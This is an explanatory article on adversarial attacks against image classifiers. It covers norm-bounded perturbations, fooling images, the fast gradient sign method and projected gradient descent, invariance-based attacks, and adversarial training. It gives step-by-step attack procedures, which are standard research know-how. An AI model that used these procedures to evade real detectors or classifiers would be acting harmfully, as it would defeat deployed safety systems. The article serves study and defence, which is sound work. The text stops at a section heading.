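# Small and large perturbations in adversarial machine learning: norm-bounded attacks and arbitrary inputs far from the data

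## Background: inputs as points, classifiers, and two early discoveries

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Some attackers corrupt the training data. Others choose the inputs to a trained model, which they can do in two ways. They can take a photograph that the model labels correctly and alter it too slightly for anyone to notice, or they can submit any input they like, including patterns unlike any photograph. Both methods can make an image classifier err with high confidence, but for partly different reasons, and a defence against one may not protect against the other.

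### Images, regions and confidences

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, and each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of *d* = 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. Brightening one pixel slightly moves the point a short distance, while switching to a different photograph usually moves it a long way.

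Each coordinate can take 256 values, so the space holds about 10<sup>7,398</sup> different images, nearly all of which look like television static. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 of them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same pictures to a range of sizes and found that the share of the space each class occupies shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. Researchers commonly assume that natural data lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and they call this set the data manifold. An input is off-manifold if it lies any distance away from that set, so a small change can move an image off the manifold and a large change can leave it on.

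A classifier labels every point in the input space, including those that represent static. For an input *x*, it computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and outputs the class with the highest score, denoted $h(x)$. The scores divide the input space into regions, one for each class, and the boundary between two regions is where their classes tie for the highest score. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) says that defence is hard partly because a secure model would need to produce good outputs for every possible input, while models in practice work well on only a tiny fraction of them.

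The scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into confidences that are all positive and add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a three-class model gives an image scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that sum gives confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The confidences depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores leaves them unchanged. Tripling the scores to 12, 6 and 3 widens the gaps and raises the confidence in cat to 99.7%.

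So a confidence measures how far the winning class leads the other classes on the list. It does not separately measure whether the input belongs to any of them. Given a photograph of a teapot, this model still has to divide 100% among cat, dog and ship. Its least confident output is an even split, and nothing in the formula pushes it towards one when the input is strange.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

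In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. OpenAI's 2017 article uses the term this way, as does *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which adds that the input need not be special in any way, as long as an adversary supplied it. This definition includes physical disguises. A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

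Most of the literature means something narrower. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reserved the term for small worst-case changes to examples from a dataset, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, for inputs "modified very slightly". (Ian Goodfellow has put his name to both senses: he is also a co-author of the OpenAI article and of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues.) The narrow sense remains standard in recent work such as *SDM* (2026) and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026). In symbols, take an input *x* with correct label *y*, which the model gets right, so that $h(x) = y$. An adversarial example is then $x' = x + \delta$ such that

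$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad h(x + \delta) \ne y.$$

Here the norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing, because the answer is correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers adopted the norm limit as a stand-in for visual similarity. If a picture has barely changed, its correct label has not changed either, so nobody needs to check it. This is convenient for experimenters, but a real attacker may have no reason to respect the limit.

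The convenience hides a choice about what an error is. Write $c(x)$ for the correct label of *x*. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three conditions that different papers use:

- prediction change, $h(x') \ne h(x)$: the model's answer has changed;
- error region, $h(x') \ne c(x')$: the answer is wrong for the altered input;
- corrupted instance, $h(x') \ne c(x)$: the answer is wrong for the original input.

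For an accurate model and a small change, the three definitions nearly coincide, so papers can often ignore the difference. With large changes, they can disagree. If the attacker turns the cat into a dog and the model answers "dog", both prediction change and corrupted instance count the correct answer as an error. If the attacker submits static, the error-region condition cannot be evaluated, because $c(x')$ does not exist.

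Many disputes in the field come from confusion between the broad and the narrow sense. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, says the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Looking for the smallest change that flips a label is a sensible way to study how unstable a model is, but someone trying to get past a malware detector would sooner use every change available and make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Gilmer and colleagues added that many papers claimed resistance to tiny changes made systems more secure, but did not describe a realistic attacker who would be limited to such changes. Even NIST's taxonomy uses both senses. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test input, with no limit on the modification, while its main text describes one as similar to the original. A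 team may therefore be right that its system resists adversarial examples in the narrow sense, even if a critic can beat that system with a crude and obvious alteration.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

The solution is to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions. The narrow definition above specifies the actions (adding any δ within the budget) and the goal (a wrong label), but not what the attacker knows.

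In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, trained parameters and training data. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, the direction in input space in which the model's confidence in a chosen class rises fastest. In OpenAI's example, the attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, computes which direction makes "cat" more probable, and changes the picture slightly in that direction. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume they do in order to test a model against the worst case, and because a defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance may soon fail.

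In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidences, but knows little or nothing else about the model. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. Restricting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than one might expect. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one.

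OpenAI illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a model that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still misclassifies as cats all the images it did before. The attacker trains a second model that does have a gradient and attacks that one. The images that fool the second model very often fool the first too.

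### From spam filters to unrecognisable images

Attacks of this kind are older than modern neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. The spammer misspells words that count heavily towards spam and adds words common in legitimate mail. Starting with the heaviest weights keeps the edits few and the message readable. Malware authors face a similar constraint because the altered program must still do its damage, but neither they nor spammers need the change to be invisible.

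Nonlinear models proved vulnerable too, although for a while there was hope that they would resist attack. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. The same year, Biggio, Roli and their collaborators followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier itself and evaded both neural networks and the type of model Šrndić and Laskov had tested.

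The discovery that made the subject famous came from research into what deep networks learn from images, rather than into security. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected the background or the structure of the object to change, but the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. The paper shows ordinary photographs beside altered copies that the network labelled "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for these images, and suggested that they sit in "pockets" of the manifold that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit.

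A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced what they called fooling images, which did not depend on an original photograph. People cannot recognise these images as anything, but networks labelled them as digits or familiar objects, in many cases with 99.99% confidence. The paper presented this result as related to the earlier one, and both expose a gap between human and machine vision, but the errors are of different kinds. A photograph of a lion with invisible alterations still shows a lion, so "lion" is the right label and "library" is wrong. None of the network's available labels is right for a field of static, and there is no original from which to measure a change.

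A third case lies between these two and resembles the way spammers evade filters. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop the picture, or re-film it from a television screen, to escape automatic detection. The pixel values change enormously, but viewers can still plainly see that it is the same match. The table compares the three cases.

| Case | Example | Correct label | What counts as an error |
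|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to an input the model handles correctly | A lion photograph with invisible alterations, which the network labels "library" | The original's, since the change is too small to alter it | Any label other than the original's |
| Large change that keeps the correct label | A boxing broadcast, cropped or re-filmed, which a detector fails to match to the original | The original's, but people have to confirm this because the size of the change cannot | Any label other than the one people give the altered input |
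| Input with no correct label | Static that the network labels "lion" | None | Any confident label; the model should spread its confidence across the classes or abstain, that is, decline to label the input |

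## Small perturbations: what l0, l2 and l-infinity limits permit

To say that an attacker may change an image only slightly, one has to choose a measure of size, and different measures permit very different pictures. Suppose that each brightness value runs from 0 to 1, so that the smallest possible change is 1/255, and let $\delta_i$ be the change to the *i*-th value. Most of the literature uses one of three norms:

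$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \ne 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The l0 norm counts the values that change, however large the changes are. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

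The inputs within the budget of an image *x* make up its norm ball, which is round only under l2. Under l-infinity, the ball is a cube centred on *x*, and the attacker may move every value up or down by as much as ε, regardless of how much the others change. Under l2, the limit applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. Under l0, the attacker can change only *k* values, but can choose which ones and change them by any amount. An l-infinity attack typically looks like faint grain over the whole picture, and an l0 attack like a scattering of bright specks.

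### The usual budgets

Two of the usual budgets come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which allowed l-infinity changes of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is still standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets for the four tracks of RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard: 8/255 in l-infinity on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100; 0.5 in l2 on CIFAR-10; and 4/255 in l-infinity on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. None of the tracks uses MNIST or l0, though researchers still study both.

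The table gives the size of some changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has *d* = 3,072 values, in each norm.

| Change | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| The whole l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| The whole l2 budget of 0.5, spent on one value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten pixels go from black to white | 30 | 5.48 | 1 |
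| One image of random static replaces another | nearly 3,072 | 22.6 | about 0.98 |

The first row follows from multiplying 8/255 by √3,072 (about 55.4). The l2 distance in the last row comes from a formula in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), which gives the expected squared distance between two uniformly random points as *d*/6, here 512.

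Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by the full l-infinity limit gives an l2 distance more than three times the l2 budget. The l2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, which is sixteen times the l-infinity limit. Repainting ten pixels far exceeds both limits, but the change is small by pixel count because 1,014 of the 1,024 pixels stay the same. So "robust to small changes" has a definite meaning only when the norm and budget are specified.

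### Why small changes are enough

The best-known explanation starts from a linear model, which gives each input value a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. A perturbation δ shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta$. With an l-infinity budget, the attacker's best choice is to move every value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the shift is

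$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1.$$

If the weights have an average magnitude *m*, the shift in the output equals ε*md*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this shift grows with *d* while the budget ε does not, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

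*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that an attacker with an $l_p$ budget of $\epsilon$ can shift a linear model's output by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. For l2 the limit is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which the attacker reaches by moving the input in the direction of *w*. The rule does not cover l0, where the attacker does best by changing the *k* values with the largest weights, ignoring signs, as far as they will go. The shift is then at most the sum of the sizes of those weights. Spammers did much the same when they edited the words that most affected a filter's decision.

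In a CIFAR-sized linear model whose weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96, an l2 budget of 0.5 by 0.28, and changing ten pixels by at most 0.30. If the attacker instead moves every value by 8/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the deliberate shift of 0.96. Models that tolerate a lot of random noise can therefore still fail under attack, and training on such noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on randomly perturbed digits, and they misclassified 86% and 90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

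How fast the shift grows with image size depends on how the weights change. If they stay at 0.01 while the image grows to 224 × 224 colour pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, the same budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 47. If they shrink so that $\|w\|_2$ stays fixed, the l-infinity shift grows only with √*d*, and the l2 shift does not grow.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the linear explanation to hold, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and if the explanation were literally right, an image and its attacked copy would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random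 direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation but not a looser one, since an attack only needs the wrong answer to gain steadily along the path, which it can do despite many slight bends.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on the shape of the regions. They sampled inputs that a network confidently assigned to one class and estimated how many dimensions those inputs occupy. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so a small change can turn any picture of a dog into one the network calls "cat". In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises. They also found, across 18 networks,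 that those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. However, the distances in the simplified model are too large to explain the attacks by themselves. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the length of changing every pixel value by 8/255.

### How attackers find the change

The linear argument leads directly to an attack. Define the loss as $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, which rises as the model's confidence in the correct label *y* falls. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes how the loss responds to each of the input values, keeps only the sign of each response, and moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

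$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. For a linear two-class model, the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

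For a network, one big step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image may not hold across the whole ball. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the image back into the ball. The procedure goes as follows.

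1. Start from a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from where it was in the original image, set it back to the limit. If it is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and keep whichever result does the most damage.

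For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. Mądry and colleagues used seven l-infinity steps of 2/255 when training on CIFAR-10. The method has changed little since. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with three random starts.

The loss has many separate local maxima inside the ball, so PGD might stop at one and miss another with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of images and found that the maxima were far apart but had nearly equal loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

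Stronger searches do find more errors, however. One CIFAR-10 network in their paper, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they have tried as the model's robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues note that this is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack may exist. Nobody can find the true value by checking every permitted image, because an 8/255 ball can hold about 10<sup>3,780</sup> of them, with 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values.

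*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step flips the label with probability at least 0.95 in certain two-class convolutional networks, where the sign of the score gives the label. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, and "most" in the title refers to those with randomly drawn weights, before any training. For an input $x$ with $d$ values, the l2 length of the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, essentially the smallest possible, unless many of the values are close to zero. For a CIFAR-sized picture of medium brightness, $\|x\|$ is about 28 and $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ about 0.5, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open.

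The proof uses three facts that hold with high probability: the score is at most a constant *a* away from zero, the gradient has length at least *C*, and the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3 within a distance of 2*a*/*C*. If an attacker follows the gradient for that distance, the slope is therefore at least 2*C*/3 throughout, and the score moves by at least 4*a*/3, which is enough to change its sign. So the score does not have to be linear, as long as its gradient stays large and points in roughly the same direction.

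The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much. It also assumes smooth components, which excludes the popular ReLU (a component that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero). It does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. But it shows that this kind of fragility can arise without bad data or bad training, because the networks it covers have not been trained on any data.

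### No boundary is best in every norm

A model hardened against one norm will not necessarily resist the others. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that in general no boundary is the best in every norm. In their example, one class lies on a sphere of radius $r_1$ and the other on a larger concentric sphere of radius $r_2$. An ideal boundary stays as far as possible from both classes. In l2, it is the sphere halfway between them, at distance $(r_2 - r_1)/2$ from every point of either class.

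The ideal boundary has a different shape in l-infinity than in l2, because the l-infinity ball is a cube, and the corners of a high-dimensional cube are far from its centre. If a cube rests on the north pole of the inner sphere and grows until its upper corners touch the outer sphere, its centre is equally far from both classes in l-infinity, so the ideal boundary passes through it. The corners touch while the cube is still small, and half its width, which is also the distance from the pole to the boundary, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in about 3,072 dimensions, that distance is 0.014, while the l2-ideal boundary is 0.15 away. A model that had learned the l-infinity boundary perfectly would therefore fail under an l2 change a tenth the size of what a model with the l2 boundary could withstand.

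Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this to explain a result on real data. Lukas Schott and his colleagues had attacked the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained against l-infinity changes, and its accuracy fell to 0% under l0 attacks and 35% under l2 attacks. Schott's group called this overfitting to one norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagreed, arguing that the model had learned what it was trained to do, and that a boundary that is good in l-infinity should be expected to do worse in l2. They added that the models Schott's group proposed had the same problem. One kept 80% accuracy under l2 attacks but only 8% under l-infinity attacks. The 35% figure also shows why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since an attack can miss errors. Mądry and colleagues had tested the same model with l2 PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, which suggests that their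 attack missed some.

The theorem shows that a conflict must exist for some shapes, but not how severe it is for photographs. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained only on l-infinity changes. The model scored 56.2% at its own budget of 8/255 and 60.7% at the usual l2 budget of 0.5, so some robustness had carried over. It scored 28.9% when the l2 budget was doubled to 1. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between robustness in a single norm and in the worst of several, for ten models from the l-infinity leaderboard.

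A model can be trained against several norms at once, but this may lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines several models, including two with the same architecture. The one trained against l1 changes alone correctly classified 8,706 of 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, while the one trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together correctly classified 8,174.

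### What the limit buys, and where it fails

Researchers assume that a change within the limit does not alter the correct label, so a program can attack ten thousand test images and score the model's answers against the original labels. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds this assumption into its definition of an adversarial change, which excludes any change that alters the true label. But a norm measures only how much the pixels change, not what the picture shows, so a change within the limit can alter the correct label and a change beyond it can preserve the label.

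A harmless change can be very large when measured by these norms. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Nobody shown the two versions separately could tell them apart, but the change is the largest possible in all three norms: 3,072 values, an l2 length of 55.4 and an l-infinity size of 1. Ordinary photographs change less, but at sharp edges a one-pixel shift still changes values by far more than 8/255.

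A norm limit can also allow changes that replace the subject of an image. At the extreme, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker with that budget could make all the test images identical, so the attack used in that paper must have been weak.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) compares two changes to an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. One is nearly invisible and has an l2 length of 24.3. The other removes the ball, leaving a strawberry as the subject, and has a length of 23.2. A model whose prediction stays the same under every l2 change up to 24.3 will therefore still label the second image a tennis ball. The same can happen with any small object,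 because covering it up takes only a small l2 change.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* for any distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone with such a distance could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

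### Robust models that miss real changes

Mistakes of the tennis-ball kind give attackers another opening. In an ordinary attack the picture still shows the same thing but the model's answer changes. An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse: the correct label changes and the model's answer does not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the idea, without a limit on the size of the change. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker looks for an $x'$ inside the norm ball such that

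$$h(x') = h(x) \quad\text{but}\quad c(x') \ne c(x).$$

Anyone who defines an error as a changed prediction will miss these cases altogether.

Jacobsen and colleagues show how such errors arise, using a simple defence for MNIST that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Most pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes nearly any l-infinity change below 0.5. But it also removes a new pen stroke of brightness 0.4, which a person can see. With that stroke added to a 1, a person may see a 4, while the model still classifies the image as a 1 because the rounded version is unchanged.

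To find these examples automatically, Jacobsen and colleagues took a digit and searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. If the closest match to an 8 was a 3, they identified the groups of pixels that differed and copied over only those needed to turn the 8 into a 3. The method changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For l-infinity, they moved every pixel as far towards the other image as the budget allowed.

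Tramèr and colleagues extended these tests and added examples that one of them had drawn by hand in a pixel editor. They showed the results to 40 people and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

| Attack on MNIST | How often people's label changed |
|---|---|
| l0, automatic | 55% |
| l-infinity at 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity at 0.4, automatic | 37% |
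| l-infinity at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense given how much contrast each limit leaves. At 0.3, an attacker can fade white ink to 0.7 and raise the black background to 0.3, which still leaves a clear contrast. At 0.4, the attacker can bring them to 0.6 and 0.4, and the original digit almost disappears.

One model had a certificate, a proof that no permitted perturbation changes its answer, for 87% of the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples drawn by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, and the perturbations had changed the right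 answer for many of these images.

Tramèr and colleagues also claim that training for robustness makes this problem worse. On the automatically generated examples at 0.3 that had changed people's minds, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while an l-infinity-trained one never did. That comparison uses only about twenty images, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network had also failed on all of them. Their better evidence is that agreement with people fell steadily as models were trained with larger budgets. They suggest that such models still do well on MNIST because its images vary so little. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8 and barely changes under l-infinity perturbations of 0.4, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

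### Replies, and training for larger budgets

These results are most damaging for large budgets. The 88% figure is for a budget of 0.4, above the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models withstood sizeable budgets. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues regard 8/255 as too small to change what people see, but budgets not much larger can change it. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another in which 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower-curtain print.

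One response is to train on both kinds of example. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, did this on MNIST and found that the order of training matters.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks, budget 0.3 | Invariance attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| On ordinary attacks only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
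| On ordinary attacks, then invariance attacks | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined model is the best compromise, though it does not match the best single result in either of the last two columns, each of which is based on only 100 test images. The automatic attack often assigned the wrong labels to its own images, so Rauter and colleagues had ten people relabel 500 of them, which is the kind of manual labelling that the norm limit was meant to avoid.

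Addepalli and colleagues tried to extend adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst inputs an attack can find, to larger budgets without human labels. Simply raising the budget works badly. On CIFAR-10, an increase from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%, because an attack at 16/255 can make a frog look partly like a deer, and training then teaches the model to label the deer-like image a frog.

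The method treats images in the ball that keep their label differently from those that may not. Up to 12/255, it trains in the ordinary way. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of step. In one, the attack is penalized for making the image look different, according to a learned measure of visual similarity, and the model is trained to give the same answer as for the original. In the other, the attack is limited only by the perturbation bound, and the training target is a blend of the model's answer for the original and its answer for an even more heavily altered copy. This lets the model become less sure of "frog" as the frog becomes harder to recognize. The step relies on the fact that large attacks on robust models tend to produce images that resemble the new class.

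On a large network, the method matched the best earlier one on unaltered images (85.3% versus 85.4% accuracy) and beat it under attack at 8/255 (58.0% versus 56.2%). At 16/255, it scored 35.3% versus 30.9% under gradient-free attacks, which Addepalli and colleagues chose because they tend to leave the label intact. They did not try much larger budgets, since changes of 32/255 alter the correct label in many cases. They also observed that high-contrast images keep their label at budgets where low-contrast ones have lost it, so any single budget will be too strict for some images and too generous for others.

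A model can be robust at a modest budget and still draw the line between classes in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet models trained at 4/255 and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two of the models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to separate it from another model, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

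The first of those figures is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because when two models always give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them, so the average has to be 50%. It does show that none of the four models consistently agreed with people. A fairer test uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

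## Defending a norm ball: adversarial training and certificates

Despite its faults, a norm limit gives the defender a known set of inputs around each training image. The attacker may submit any input in this set, and the model should give it the image's label. Adversarial training searches this set for the worst input and trains the model on it. Certification methods try to prove that no input in the set changes the model's answer.

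### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss anywhere in its norm ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over labelled examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack such as PGD approximates the solution. With the CIFAR-10 settings from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), one training step goes roughly like this.

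1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled images, and move each to a random point in its 8/255 ball.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the labels of the originals.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.

The next batch needs fresh attacks because the model has changed. The method relies on the norm limit in step 3, because that step copies the old label onto the new image without anyone looking at the image.

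Many versions of adversarial training also include the loss on unaltered images. Durgule weighted the two losses equally. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a popular variant, and gave the adversarial term five times as much weight as the ordinary one.

A training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also need much more data. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model trained on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, which has only 60,000 images. Its training took more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations.

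Training on a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, saves computation but can fail abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained this way at 4/255 kept 61.6% accuracy under strong attack. At 16/255, the network classified 74.6% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones, because it had learned to withstand only the single large step. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs, and a guard that prevented collapse in all four runs tried. With the guard, a small CIFAR-10 network scored 50.44% under one strong attack, compared with 50.51% for a network trained with a multi-step attack.

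### Where the best models stand

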